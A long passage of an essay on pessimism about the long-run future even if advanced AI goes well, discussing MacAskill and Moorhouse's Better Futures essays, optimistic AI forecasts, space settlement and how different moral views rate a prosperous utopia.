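# The case for pessimism about the long-run future even if advanced AI goes well

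## What the pessimists claim and which forecasts they answer

Most writing about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) concerns disasters in which systems escape human control or help someone kill a great many people. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that even if none of that happens, the following centuries and beyond could still go badly, or at least much worse than they needed to.

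In this argument, advanced AI going well means three things. AI is aligned, meaning that it does what the people responsible for it intend and does not seize power. Humanity survives this century, meaning that it avoids extinction, AI takeover and other near-total losses of value. AI also makes the world very rich. These conditions don't guarantee that the people instructing AI want anything good or have thought much about what they want.

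A social media feed can be aligned on the definition above and still work against what its users want in the long term. Its algorithm exploits a short-term preference to keep them scrolling, which is what the company built it to do. Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, uses feeds as his example of misaligned AI in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), because he defines alignment as AI acting on "what we collectively really want over the long-term". On that definition, an aligned AI leads to a good future almost automatically. But the hard part, finding out what people collectively want and getting companies to build it, then becomes part of alignment, whereas the narrower definition treats it as a separate problem.

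### A scale for the future

Judging whether a future is "much worse than it needed to be" requires a measure. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025) provides one in *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly co-written with Fin Moorhouse for the research organisation Forethought. He divides the problem into survival and flourishing, and defines flourishing as how good we should expect the future to be, given that we survive, as a share of how good the best feasible future would be.

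The best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile of possible outcomes. On a scale where extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future has a value of 1, a mostly-great future has a value of at least 0.5.

Gambles give meaning to the numbers in between. Take some future F, and suppose it is exactly as good as a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. Then

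v(F) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

Anyone who gives a future a value of 0.3 must think that a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction is a better prospect than getting the 0.3 future for certain. This is hard to accept if the 0.3 future is peaceful, happy and rich, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their view is not intuitively obvious when put this way. They add that a gamble can be the better prospect and still be wrong to take, because it risks other people's lives. The scale also assumes a moral view that can compare any two prospects, which some reasonable moral views don't do.

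### Three claims

People who are gloomy about a world with aligned AI may believe quite different things.

Some believe that the future will be good but far below what was possible, scoring above 0 but nowhere near 1. The people living in it may still be delighted with it. MacAskill holds this view, and guesses that a future in which we survive will probably achieve less than a tenth of what it could. He says his series is mainly about making good futures better. He takes the risk of vast suffering seriously, but expects people to miss chances to create wonderful things more often than they create terrible ones.

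Others believe that competition between companies, states or value systems will determine what happens, without any person or group choosing it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues defend a version of this view in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which people gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them.

Some pessimists believe the future will contain more suffering than happiness, which puts its value below 0 and makes it worse than extinction. Brian Tomasik, an essayist who prioritizes reducing suffering over other goals, has long argued that settling space would probably increase total suffering, even if human values guided the process.

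You can hold any one of these claims and reject the other two. A united humanity might deliberate carefully, choose a mediocre future and get it. A regime in complete control might fill its territory with misery, which would be bad on balance even though someone was steering. Uncontrolled competition might happen to produce an excellent future. The claims also need different evidence. Whether a happy, wealthy society can still miss most of what was possible is largely a question in ethics. Whether anyone will be steering depends on economics, politics, and how selection works among firms and AI systems. Whether the future will be bad on balance depends on who will exist, how they will live, and how much some people's suffering should count against others' happiness.

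The usual arguments about AI make it easy to overlook a future that is prosperous and run by humans but second-rate. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. The first expects whoever builds superintelligence first to dominate everyone else. The second expects humanity to lose control and probably die out, and the paper also puts the gradual surrender of control to AI in this group. The third expects AI to take over many human tasks without overturning civilisation. A prosperous but second-rate human future is compatible with the first and third doctrines, though it isn't what defines either of them.

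### The optimistic forecasts

The fullest statement of the hopeful view is Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The essay describes what the world might look like if everything goes right in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines powerful AI as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work on its own for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026.

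His boldest forecasts are about biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make these discoveries, which suggests to him that talent is scarce. Powerful AI would supply much more of it and could raise the rate of discovery tenfold or more. He doubts that it could manage a hundredfold, because cells grow at their own pace and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. A tenfold increase would fit fifty to a hundred years of progress into five to ten. Medicine would prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

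Amodei is less confident about economics and politics than about laboratory science. His "dream scenario" is economic growth of 20% a year in the developing world, enough to bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person within the decade. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy or peace. It might well favour autocrats, who have obvious uses for better propaganda and surveillance, so he wants a coalition of democracies to take the lead in AI and use it. In the long run, he expects AI to become so cheap and capable that the present economic system no longer makes sense, and he doesn't claim to know what will replace it. Part of the answer might be a universal basic income, or an economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people using judgement derived from human values. Readers who worry about who will be in control may not find that last idea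 reassuring.

Altman's essay, published in June 2025, is shorter and looser. He tentatively predicts AI systems that reach novel insights in 2026 and robots that do real-world tasks in 2027. He expects intelligence and energy to become so abundant in the 2030s that, with good governance, "we can theoretically have anything else". Feedback loops would drive this progress, with AI speeding up AI research and robots building more robots, chip factories and data centres. His plan is to solve alignment first, then make superintelligence cheap and widely available without letting any person, company or country hold too much of it. Society would set broad limits on its use, but he leaves open how it should do so and wants a conversation about that to start soon. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 Altman was thinking about what comes after superintelligence, the first time in over a decade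 that he had considered "the next thing".

Both essays end at roughly the point in the future where the pessimists' arguments start. Amodei avoids space exploration and uploaded minds because he thinks that they sound like science fiction and put people off. He also expects uploading to take longer than the ten years he covers. He says little about the dangers, which a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, discusses, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Altman mentions space colonisation once, as something that might begin around 2035, and doesn't discuss who would own what the colonists find.

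Neither writer considers how people should treat AI systems that turn out to have experiences or interests. Altman counts it as a human advantage that we are built to care about other people and "don't care very much about machines". If some machines can suffer, that indifference is essentially the problem. So every prediction in the two essays could come true, including cures for cancer and nearly free energy, without settling any of the three pessimistic claims.

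Amodei ends his essay with something like a theory of the long run. He thinks intuitions about fairness, cooperation and autonomy are hard to argue with and build on one another in a way that destructive impulses don't. In his view, they eventually lead to the rule of law, democracy and Enlightenment values, which is where humanity was already heading, at least as a statistical tendency. This is in tension with his own discussion of politics, where he calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". His theory also implies that the future can go well with nobody in charge of it, since the good outcome comes from what he describes as a million small decisions. The pessimists can grant that such a tendency has existed, but they doubt that it will continue once AI has changed the conditions that produced it, or that it leads anywhere near the best we could do.

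### From a forum post to a research programme

Arguments for both sides of this dispute had been published before either essay appeared. *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future*, a 2021 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, lists seven reasons to expect dystopia if humanity survives and four to expect utopia.

Several of the pessimists' reasons concern competition. Marketing and political persuasion keep improving, and may eventually lead people to act in ways that no longer reflect their values. Almost all animals, and almost all humans until recently, have lived at the edge of starvation, so the present surplus may be temporary. Values that favour conquest and reproduction tend to spread at the expense of gentler ones. Other reasons concern human nature. Caring about strangers is recent and uneven, and people can have some of the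 things they want, such as rank, only if others go without.

On the hopeful side, most people would like the world to be good for everyone as long as they don't have to give up much for it, and technology keeps reducing how much they would have to give up. Life has been improving for most people, and past claims that the world was in decline have mostly been wrong. Cooperative groups also often beat aggressive ones, because their members can trust each other.

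AI strengthens both lists. It could let one ruthless person achieve what now requires many people to agree, and it could speed up selection among companies and AI models. It could also reduce scarcity and provide advisers everybody trusts, which would prevent many coordination failures. The post doesn't weigh these considerations or reach a verdict. In the comments, one reader argued that most bad values rest on mistakes that future reflection will correct. Another answered that people cling to some of these mistakes for status, and might ask their AI systems to make those mistakes permanent. A third expected vast suffering from AI that is almost but not quite aligned, which is a serious worry but assumes that AI has not gone well.

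*Better Futures*, published in August 2025, develops one strand of this into a sustained argument. The 2021 list is mostly about bad forces beating good ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that even if the good forces win, they could miss a mostly-great future, because it may be a narrow target. Even a common-sense utopia, a rich, free and happy society on roughly today's values, might fall far short on "fussy" moral views, which count few futures as mostly great. The series also argues that people probably won't home in on the target by default, that choices made this century can have lasting effects, and that there are useful things to do now. MacAskill writes that the strongest objection to the whole approach concerns the last claim, since nobody knows how tractable the work is.

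### How long and how large the long run is

Writers in this debate often have in mind a civilisation spread over many galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse call widespread settlement beyond the solar system feasible, "and even likely". They cite *Eternity in six hours* (2013), in which Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg worked out what such settlement would require under known physics.

In their scheme, machines mine Mercury and turn the material into solar collectors that orbit the sun. The collectors power more mining, so the whole planet is used up in about 31 years. The energy then goes to launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, that fire probes at other galaxies. Each probe carries a 30-gram device that can copy itself using rock from an asteroid, so a single probe that arrives is enough to start settling a galaxy. For these probes, the most energy-intensive launch method uses about six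 hours of the sun's output. With a copying device of 500 tons, their upper limit, the launch could use 11,400 years of the sun's output, which is still a short time by cosmic standards.

The calculation depends on two large assumptions: that people will eventually be able to do anything that nature does, including self-replication, and that they can automate any task. It also doesn't show whether anyone will want to go. Armstrong and Sandberg think a society is unlikely to devote itself to one such project, but they argue that a wealthy civilisation could do it with a small share of its resources.

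Physics does set a limit. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so even light that leaves Earth today will never catch up with the most distant galaxies. Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the edge of what we can affect at 16.5 billion light years, against 46.4 billion for what we can observe. The ratio of the two volumes is

(16.5 / 46.4)³ ≈ 0.045,

which fits Ord's statement that we could ever affect fewer than 5% of the galaxies now in view. The share is shrinking all the time. If the expansion turns out not to keep accelerating, these limits no longer hold.

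The usual round figures for the reachable region are 20 billion galaxies and about 10²² stars. Armstrong and Sandberg get a lower count of 4.13 billion galaxies for probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light, partly because they count only bright galaxies. The astronomy paper *A Map of the Universe* puts the number of stars that our radio signals will ever pass at about 2 × 10²¹. A factor of five hardly matters here, because even the lower number of stars, divided equally among ten billion people, would give each person 200 billion, roughly as many as the Milky Way contains.

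We may have little time to decide how to use the resources in space. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that the first waves of settlement would capture essentially all the resources we will ever have, and that these waves could begin within years or decades if AI sets off explosive industrial growth. MacAskill says that his case for better futures also matters on timescales much shorter than trillions of years, so readers can set aside the settlement of other galaxies and still consider it.

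## Arguments from ethics: how much of the possible value a good future could miss

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), the second essay in the *Better Futures* series, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a rich and happy future could still miss most of what was possible. "Eutopia" is their word for a future with at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one. They compare reaching it to sailing to an uninhabited island. This essay covers only the size of the island, meaning how large a target eutopia is, and leaves whether the crew would steer towards it to the next essay. Here they assume that nobody tries much harder than people do today to bring about the best outcome, whatever that turns out to be.

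MacAskill and Moorhouse's test case is common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it if they like, and all are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they can choose between many cultures and groups. Bargaining has replaced war, science advances without endangering anyone, nature has recovered, and hardly any animals or digital minds suffer. Someone who mainly wants people to be able to live as they choose will probably think this is at least half as good as the best future we could get. MacAskill and Moorhouse call that attitude "easygoing liberalism" and think it is probably wrong.

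### Mistakes that wouldn't make anyone unhappy

A society like this still has to make very large decisions, and it could get them badly wrong without any of its members feeling the loss.

One ethical question is how many people there should be. On the total view in population ethics, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. A blissful civilisation of a hundred billion people would then miss nearly all the possible value, because the reachable universe could support far more people. But making civilisation as large as possible is no safer. On critical-level views, a life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing is above some positive level, and subtracts value if it is below. On the total view, 10 trillion people with a wellbeing of 1 each have ten times the value of 10 billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each. With a critical level of 5, the smaller population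 is worth 950 billion and the larger one is worth minus 40 trillion, so creating nobody would be much better than creating the larger population. Digital workers that someone runs for a single task and then switches off might fall below the critical level even if they enjoy every moment.

People will also have to decide what they owe to digital minds. If people own digital minds the way they now own AI systems and other software, the minds might be far worse off than they could have been, even if none of them suffers. Switching one off may amount to killing it, and owning a being with moral status may be wrong even if it likes its work. A society that accepted these concerns might give digital minds full rights, including the vote. Digital minds could multiply much faster than humans, so they would soon make up most of the electorate and run most of society. Anyone who thinks human values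 are distinctively important could see that as the loss of almost everything worthwhile.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. Hedonists think only good and bad experiences matter. Objective-list theorists also count things like knowledge, friendship and beauty. Preference theorists think a life goes well when you get what you want. The disagreement hardly matters today, because money, health and education help people on all three accounts. It would matter a great deal to a civilisation that could design new kinds of mind, since it could make beings that live in permanent bliss, know nothing and have no friends. An objective-list theorist might see a universe full of these "happiness machines" as almost worthless, while a hedonist might see a universe full of art, friendship and achievement as a huge waste of resources that could have run them.

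Finally, someone has to decide who gets the rest of the universe. If the rule is first come, first served, a few people who are unusually willing and able to grab resources could end up with nearly all of them. Giving everyone alive an equal share would avoid that, but if trade is limited, many shares will end up with people who have no use for them, squander them or do harm with them. Some environmentalists, and some people whose priority is preventing suffering, would want to keep most of space as a permanent nature reserve. Anyone who thinks a planet of flourishing lives is better than bare rock will think the reserve wastes most of the possible value.

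MacAskill and Moorhouse add many more examples. A broadly liberal society might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries ban most recreational drugs. It might permit some suffering out of respect for autonomy, which would be a grave error if suffering matters far more than happiness. They don't say which answers are right, but argue that often no option would turn out well on most reasonable moral views.

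That much is convincing, but the size of the losses is less so. Choosing the wrong account of wellbeing loses almost all the possible value only if nearly all of that value comes from one thing. Someone who cares about happiness, knowledge and friendship would think happiness machines are a poor use of a galaxy, but might still judge that they achieve a third of the possible value. The size of the loss therefore depends a lot on how different failings combine.

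### Do failings add or multiply?

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the dimensions of a future's value multiply. A world of happy, free people who are all clones could fall far short of the ideal, and so could a world of happy, very diverse drones. They compare this to a person who has good health, close relationships and plenty of money, but also severe depression. This person would have one of the best lives available today if not for the depression, yet their wellbeing may be closer to the median than to the top.

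In one toy model, the value of the future is the product of N factors. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, whatever values the others take. A single very low factor can make the future's value low even when the average factor is high. For instance, the factors 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

Each factor has a mean of 1/2, so the mean value of the future is (1/2)ᴺ. For N = 5 that is 1/32, or about 0.03. The probability that the product V is greater than some number x is

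P(V > x) = 1 − x · [1 + L + L²/2! + … + Lᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)!], where L = −ln x.

In this example, the best feasible future is the one at the 99.9th percentile, which for N = 5 scores about 0.48. A future must then score at least 0.24 to be mostly great, and only about 1.5% of futures do. The official definition of the best feasible future uses the 99.99th percentile, which raises the benchmark to 0.64 and lowers the share of mostly great futures to about 0.6%.

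The five factors are probably not independent. A society that thinks carefully about digital minds will probably think carefully about population ethics too, and a careless one may get both wrong. MacAskill works out the extreme case, in which all five factors always take the same value. The mean of the product then rises from 1/32 to 1/6, even though each factor's average stays the same. The benchmark also rises, to about 0.995, and about 13% of futures reach at least half of it.

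Multiplying the factors matters even more than their independence. If the factors are independent but the value of the future is their average rather than their product, more than two thirds of futures are mostly great.

| How the five factors combine | Mean value | 99.9th percentile | Share reaching half of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied, independent | 0.03 | 0.48 | 1.5% |
| Multiplied, always equal | 0.17 | 0.995 | 13% |
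| Averaged, independent | 0.50 | 0.87 | 69% |

The two means for multiplied factors and the 0.48 come from the *Better Futures* essays. The other figures, including all the shares, were calculated for this comparison.

The argument depends on whether more of one good can make up for a lack of another. For some pairs it clearly can't. On the total view, the number of people is multiplied by how well each of them lives, so a vast population whose lives are worth nothing has no value. It is much less obvious that goods such as variety and freedom combine in this way. Many people would think that a free and happy world with little variety had kept most of its value.

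The benefit of getting one factor exactly right depends on how many factors there are. With five, it doubles the expected value of the future from 1/32 to 1/16. With a hundred, it also doubles the expected value, but from roughly 10⁻³⁰, so the result is still practically nothing. If value is that fragile, fixing one factor at a time achieves little, and only something that improves many decisions at once will help. MacAskill notes the awkward implication that a single decision-maker who might get everything right can be a better bet than many who will certainly get some things wrong, even if the single one does slightly worse on each question. He says the argument needs careful handling, given the terrible record of centralised power.

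The model also leaves out futures that are worse than extinction, because a product of numbers between 0 and 1 can't be negative. This omission is serious because a civilisation could spread suffering wild animals to other planets or run vast numbers of miserable digital minds. Allowing negative factors would not fix the model on its own, because two negative factors multiply to a positive number, so a future with two terrible failings could be rated as good.

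Some people go further and think that no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* points out how much this matters in practice, since even if only a small minority of beings in a future suffered extremely, there could still be a vast number of them. So 0.03 is the mean of a distribution with the bottom cut off. The real mean could be lower, or even negative, in which case giving humanity more power over the universe might do harm.

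### Which moral views are fussy

The product model is only a toy model, so MacAskill and Moorhouse also examine what the main types of moral view imply. They call a view fussy if very few of the futures we might get by default, say less than 1%, are mostly great according to that view. They consider only views that satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, because their gamble-based scale requires this. They then ask how the value a civilisation could achieve changes as it controls more resources.

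On linear views such as total utilitarianism, twice the resources can produce twice the value. A flourishing civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would therefore achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value, assuming nobody else put the other galaxies to good use. Common-sense utopia, which stays in our solar system, would achieve far less.

A civilisation that controls the resources must also use them well. If it uses a share s of the resources it can reach and gets, on average, a fraction e of the possible value from each unit, it achieves s × e of the total possible value. Using 80% of the resources at 60% efficiency gives 0.48, just short of a mostly great future.

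MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the typical use of resources to do much worse than 60%. They think value per unit of resources has a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few uses are many times better than nearly all the others. Wealth, city sizes and scientific citations are distributed this way, and the cost-effectiveness of global health programmes seems to be too. They think experiences might be as well. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and Dostoevsky valued a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy at ten years of life. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that either man would have made the trade. They also cite a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

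Fat tails in the intensity of experiences, the sizes of cities and citation counts are not strong evidence about the far future. Intensity isn't the same as value, and cities and citations have fat tails partly because popular things attract more attention, which has nothing to do with how good an experience can be. The better argument is that there are astronomically many ways to arrange matter into minds and lives, and human brains are a tiny fraction of them. It would be surprising if an arrangement that nobody had optimised was even half as good as the best. Also, if you are merely unsure whether the distribution of value has a fat tail, your overall distribution has one, because the fat-tailed possibility accounts for most of the probability at the extremes.

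Two other kinds of unbounded view get little attention in the essay. On one, value grows faster than resources, so it could be worth accepting a high risk of extinction to settle space slightly sooner. On the other, value grows more slowly than resources but without limit, and this view would have most of the drawbacks of both linear and bounded views.

### Ceilings on value

Linear views imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is vastly better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Most people find this hard to believe. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that putting an upper limit on value usually doesn't help, even though one flourishing solar system could then get most of the way to that limit.

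Suppose first that the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe. The universe is probably far larger than the part we can observe, and may be infinite, so it very likely contains a huge number of other civilisations. Call the value of everything outside our control B, and let x be what humanity adds. If f is the curve that levels off, then

f(B + x) ≈ f(B) + f′(B) · x,

because x is tiny compared with B and any smooth curve looks straight if you zoom in far enough. The value of what we do is then roughly proportional to x, just as on a linear view, and the view is fussy for the same reasons.

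To avoid this, the ceiling has to apply to the difference humanity makes, regardless of what happens elsewhere. It also has to be low enough for us to get near it, or we would again be on the straight part of the curve. The result then depends on how bads are weighed against goods. You could apply the curve to the goods and the bads separately and add the two results, or you could subtract the bads from the goods and apply the curve to what remains.

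A simple curve shows the difference. Let one unit be the amount of good in a common-sense utopia, or an equally weighty amount of bad. Let x units of good have the value f(x) = x/(1 + x), and let x units of bad have the value −f(x). One common-sense utopia is then worth 0.5, half the ceiling of 1. Consider a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and another with 5 units of good and no bad.

| Future | Separately: f(goods) − f(bads) | Jointly: f(goods − bads) |
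|---|---|---|
| 10 good, 1 bad | 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 | f(9) = 0.90 |
| 5 good, 0 bad | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The smaller future, with no bads, is twice as good as the larger one if you count goods and bads separately, but worse if you count them jointly.

MacAskill and Moorhouse find it more natural to count goods and bads separately, but this leads to an extreme result. Imagine that a civilisation fills all 10²² stars we can reach, and that everything goes perfectly except in one star system, which is as bad as common-sense utopia is good. The goods bring the future's value almost to 1. The bads subtract at least 0.5, because a single solar system's worth of good was already halfway up the curve and bads work the same way. So the future isn't mostly great, even though all but one part in 10²² of it is excellent. According to a footnote in *No Easy Eutopia*, the same share of the world's roughly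 $400 trillion in wealth would be about four millionths of a cent. Many people also find it plausible that the worst futures are worse than the best are good, in which case even smaller amounts of bad would keep the future from being mostly great.

That leaves joint counting, with a low ceiling on the difference humanity makes, as the only easygoing type of view the paper finds. On this view, one bad system among 10²² hardly matters. The paper raises several objections to it.

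The main objection to counting happiness and misery jointly is that tiny changes can make a huge difference to how good a future is. A future with a million galaxies full of misery, and just enough galaxies full of happiness to cancel them out, would have a value of 0, as bad as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make that future mostly great, which seems absurd.

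Any view based only on the difference we make also violates the principle of stochastic dominance. Such a view can rank option A above option B even when B gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of total value.

If the value of a future can fall without limit, or to a very low limit, a small chance of a terrible future outweighs a large chance of an excellent one, and extinction may seem better than survival. That conclusion might not follow if aliens would probably settle our part of the universe in our absence and would be more likely than we are to create a terrible future. If there is a limit, then once things are nearly that bad, it could be worth risking any amount of extra suffering for a chance of enough happiness to balance the suffering that already existed.

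These problems are real, but alone they don't settle much, because the rival views have bad implications too. Linear views favour the 0.001% gamble, and separate counting makes one bad star system matter more than almost everything else in the universe. MacAskill and Moorhouse also stress that easygoing views are only a small share of the possible views. But we can't infer much about how likely each type of view is to be true from how many types there are. Someone who is already confident that common-sense utopia is wonderful could reasonably treat that as evidence for easygoing views.

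### A bounded view that is still fussy

MacAskill has since proposed a bounded view of his own in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that came out of his work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. The total view implies that, if digital minds are possible, the best use of a fixed stock of resources is to find the mind that produces the most wellbeing per unit of resources and copy it as many times as physics allows. MacAskill thinks that a universe of identical blissful minds would be much worse than one of varied and excellent lives, and that most existing theories in population ethics imply the opposite. On his view, each new life or experience adds less value the more similar ones already exist.

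His toy version has nine types of experience in a three-by-three grid. Wellbeing of one type also counts towards the neighbouring cells, and a cell with total wellbeing x contributes x/(1 + x), which is always less than 1. Copies of a single type can reach at most six cells, so a universe of copies is always worth less than 6, while a varied one can approach 9. The full theory would have at least trillions of trillions of cells, and each type would reach only a very small fraction of them, so a universe of copies would achieve almost none of the possible value.

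This view limits how much value a future can have, but it also means that fewer futures come close to that limit. In a follow-up, *The Saturation View: some responses*, MacAskill points out that a future could contain only joyful and highly diverse lives and still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value. This would happen if all those lives were recognisably human in origin, with nothing alien or artificial. Years earlier, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had made the related point that a mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might replay one perfect experience until the end of time. Katja Grace, another AI researcher, replied that it doesn't seem so hard to do better than that.

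The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that if you start with identical best lives and add variety, you make some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill replies that the same objection would rule out valuing art or nature for its own sake. He adds that most people, if they could live for an extraordinarily long time, would choose a variety of wonderful experiences over endless repeats of the best one. He doesn't claim the view is true. He thinks the strongest argument against it is that it also makes the badness of similar suffering level off, so that in a very bad world, adding a great deal more of it counts for almost nothing.

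### Putting several views on one scale

Most people aren't certain of any of these theories, so they need a way to combine them. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the difficulty with a person who thinks three utilitarian views are equally likely to be true. Two of the views are bounded and count goods and bads jointly, so they are easygoing.

| Future | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
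|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The simplest method is to average each row. Common-sense utopia then scores (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3 ≈ 0.53, which barely qualifies as mostly great. But this method assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views, which the views themselves don't require. The numbers in a column show only how differences compare within that view, so you can multiply a whole column by any positive number without changing what the view implies.

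Setting the best feasible future to 1 in every column also gives the unbounded view less weight when more turns out to be at stake, which seems absurd for a view that cares about scale. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we can affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using this method would have responded by giving the unbounded view less than a billionth of its former weight in decisions of a fixed size.

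MacAskill and Moorhouse prefer either to scale the views so that their values vary by the same amount over some standard set of outcomes, or to compare the views in pairs. The unbounded view and the view bounded only above treat suffering identically, so in a pairwise comparison the worst future should get the same number on both. That means multiplying the unbounded column by 10,000. The two bounded views already agree about every future better than extinction, so they can stay as they are. Common-sense utopia now averages about 0.87 and the best feasible future about 3,334, so common-sense utopia achieves less than 0.03% of the possible value, even though the probabilities of the three views haven't changed.

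The scale can also reverse a decision. Suppose you can choose between two strategies with these probabilities:

| Strategy | Near-best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Worst future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

If you count a near-best future as 1 and average the original columns, the safety-focused strategy is worth about 0.53 and the upside-focused one about −333, which is far worse than extinction. On the pairwise scale, they are worth about 167 and 1,667, so the upside-focused strategy is worth ten times as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse find that the safety-focused strategy is slightly ahead with the variance method.

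They tentatively conclude that the unbounded view should have the most influence over choices between futures that are better than extinction, so even a fair compromise between fussy and easygoing views ends up fussy. In a footnote they suggest one way to resist this conclusion, which is that someone who didn't yet know what the universe was like might want unbounded views to have the most influence in worlds where it is possible to create far more value than we ever could, and therefore little influence in ours. They call such comparisons "very thorny" and say that they don't want to push strong conclusions. That caution seems right, because the result moves from 53% to 0.03% with the choice of scale and so can't do much to persuade someone who doesn't already find the fussy views more plausible.

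### Would anyone take the gamble?

If common-sense utopia is less than half as good as the best feasible future, then a gamble with a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction is better than a certainty of common-sense utopia. (Eutopia is worth at least 0.9, so the gamble is worth at least 0.54.) Few people would want to give up a world of free and wonderfully happy people for that gamble. This is a bigger problem for MacAskill and Moorhouse than it may seem, because their scale is based on such gambles. Someone who firmly believes that common-sense utopia is a better prospect than the gamble has an easygoing view by definition.

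Their reply, that a gamble can be the better prospect and still be wrong to take, explains some of the reluctance, but probably not all of it. Most people would still hope for common-sense utopia if the decision were out of their hands and they were only waiting to hear whether the world would get that or the gamble. Some of that hope may come from concern for people now alive, whom extinction would kill. That concern has little to do with how much value a distant civilisation could create.

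MacAskill and Moorhouse also give reasons to distrust the intuition. People are insensitive to scale, and will often pay about as much to solve a small problem as to solve a much larger one of the same kind, so they may not grasp the difference between one solar system and 20 billion galaxies. People also tend to think that their lives would be nearly perfect if they had just one more thing, and after getting it they find plenty left to want. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that utopias look nearly perfect for the same reason, and that people who had lived in one for a while would see how much better it could be. But it could also be that people are never satisfied, in which case their wanting more would not be evidence about how good their world is.

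Another objection is that some moral views don't rank every pair of outcomes, and so don't fit the scale. You might think that happiness and suffering are different kinds of thing with no exchange rate between them, or that a small civilisation of artists can't be compared with a large one of contented farmers. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit in a footnote that assuming a complete ranking is "a very substantive assumption". For someone with an incomplete ranking, it may make no sense to ask whether common-sense utopia achieves more than half of the possible value. They can still think that a future with happiness machines and no friendship has lost something enormous, so the objection weakens the percentages more than it weakens the list of possible mistakes.

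Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*, a reply to MacAskill's draft on saturation, rejects the idea that a theorist can work out the best future with a formula. The institute, which trains and funds people who build AI, draws on John Stuart Mill's argument that people learn which lives are good through "experiments in living". If knowledge of what is worth wanting comes from people who haven't lived yet, nobody can put it into a value function today. On this account, variety matters mainly because it lets people develop and discover things, and a formula that rewards variety for its own sake fails to capture why it matters.

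This is a good reason not to let anyone design a future by formula, but a weaker reason to think that good futures are easy to reach. The institute accepts that some futures are much better than others. If people find out what is valuable through free experiment, a prosperous society that stops experimenting too early could miss most of it and never know. MacAskill and Moorhouse list a similar worry, that the first generation able to fix its values permanently will do so before thinking them through.

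The last difficulty is how to feel about the conclusion. A future that scores 0.001 need not be bleak, because the score only compares it with something even better. On a linear view, common-sense utopia might score far less than that, even though everyone in it would be as happy and free as described. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that many of the futures that fall short would be "truly wonderful, in absolute terms". The loss consists mostly of people who never exist and experiences that nobody has. Someone who thinks it is no loss when a happy person is never born can dismiss most of the argument from scale, but not the arguments about how a civilisation treats the minds it does create.

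## Arguments about reflection and bargaining: would people with wise advisers aim for the best future?

People can sometimes hit a narrow target because they aim for it. Hardly any of the ways to shape a lump of metal produce something that flies, but aeroplanes are common because people wanted to fly and worked out how. People in a rich and peaceful world might likewise work out what the best future is and build it, even if few possible futures come close.

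MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this reply to their own argument in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the third essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series. They now ask whether the crew in the sailing comparison will steer towards the island. Most people with power might come to want the best future and know what it looks like. If only a few do, they might bargain with everyone else. People might also reach the best future while pursuing other things, without anyone aiming for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think bargaining is the most likely route, though it needs the right conditions.

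### Wanting what is best, whatever it is

Two people may both help the poor, believing that this is the best thing to do, but have different motives. One wants to help the poor and would carry on even after learning that something else was better. The other wants to do whatever is best and would switch. Philosophers call the first motive *de re* and the second *de dicto*. Similarly, a customer who asks for the manager may want to see a friend who has that job, or may have a complaint for whoever is in charge. If a new manager took over, only the customer with the complaint would want to see the new one.

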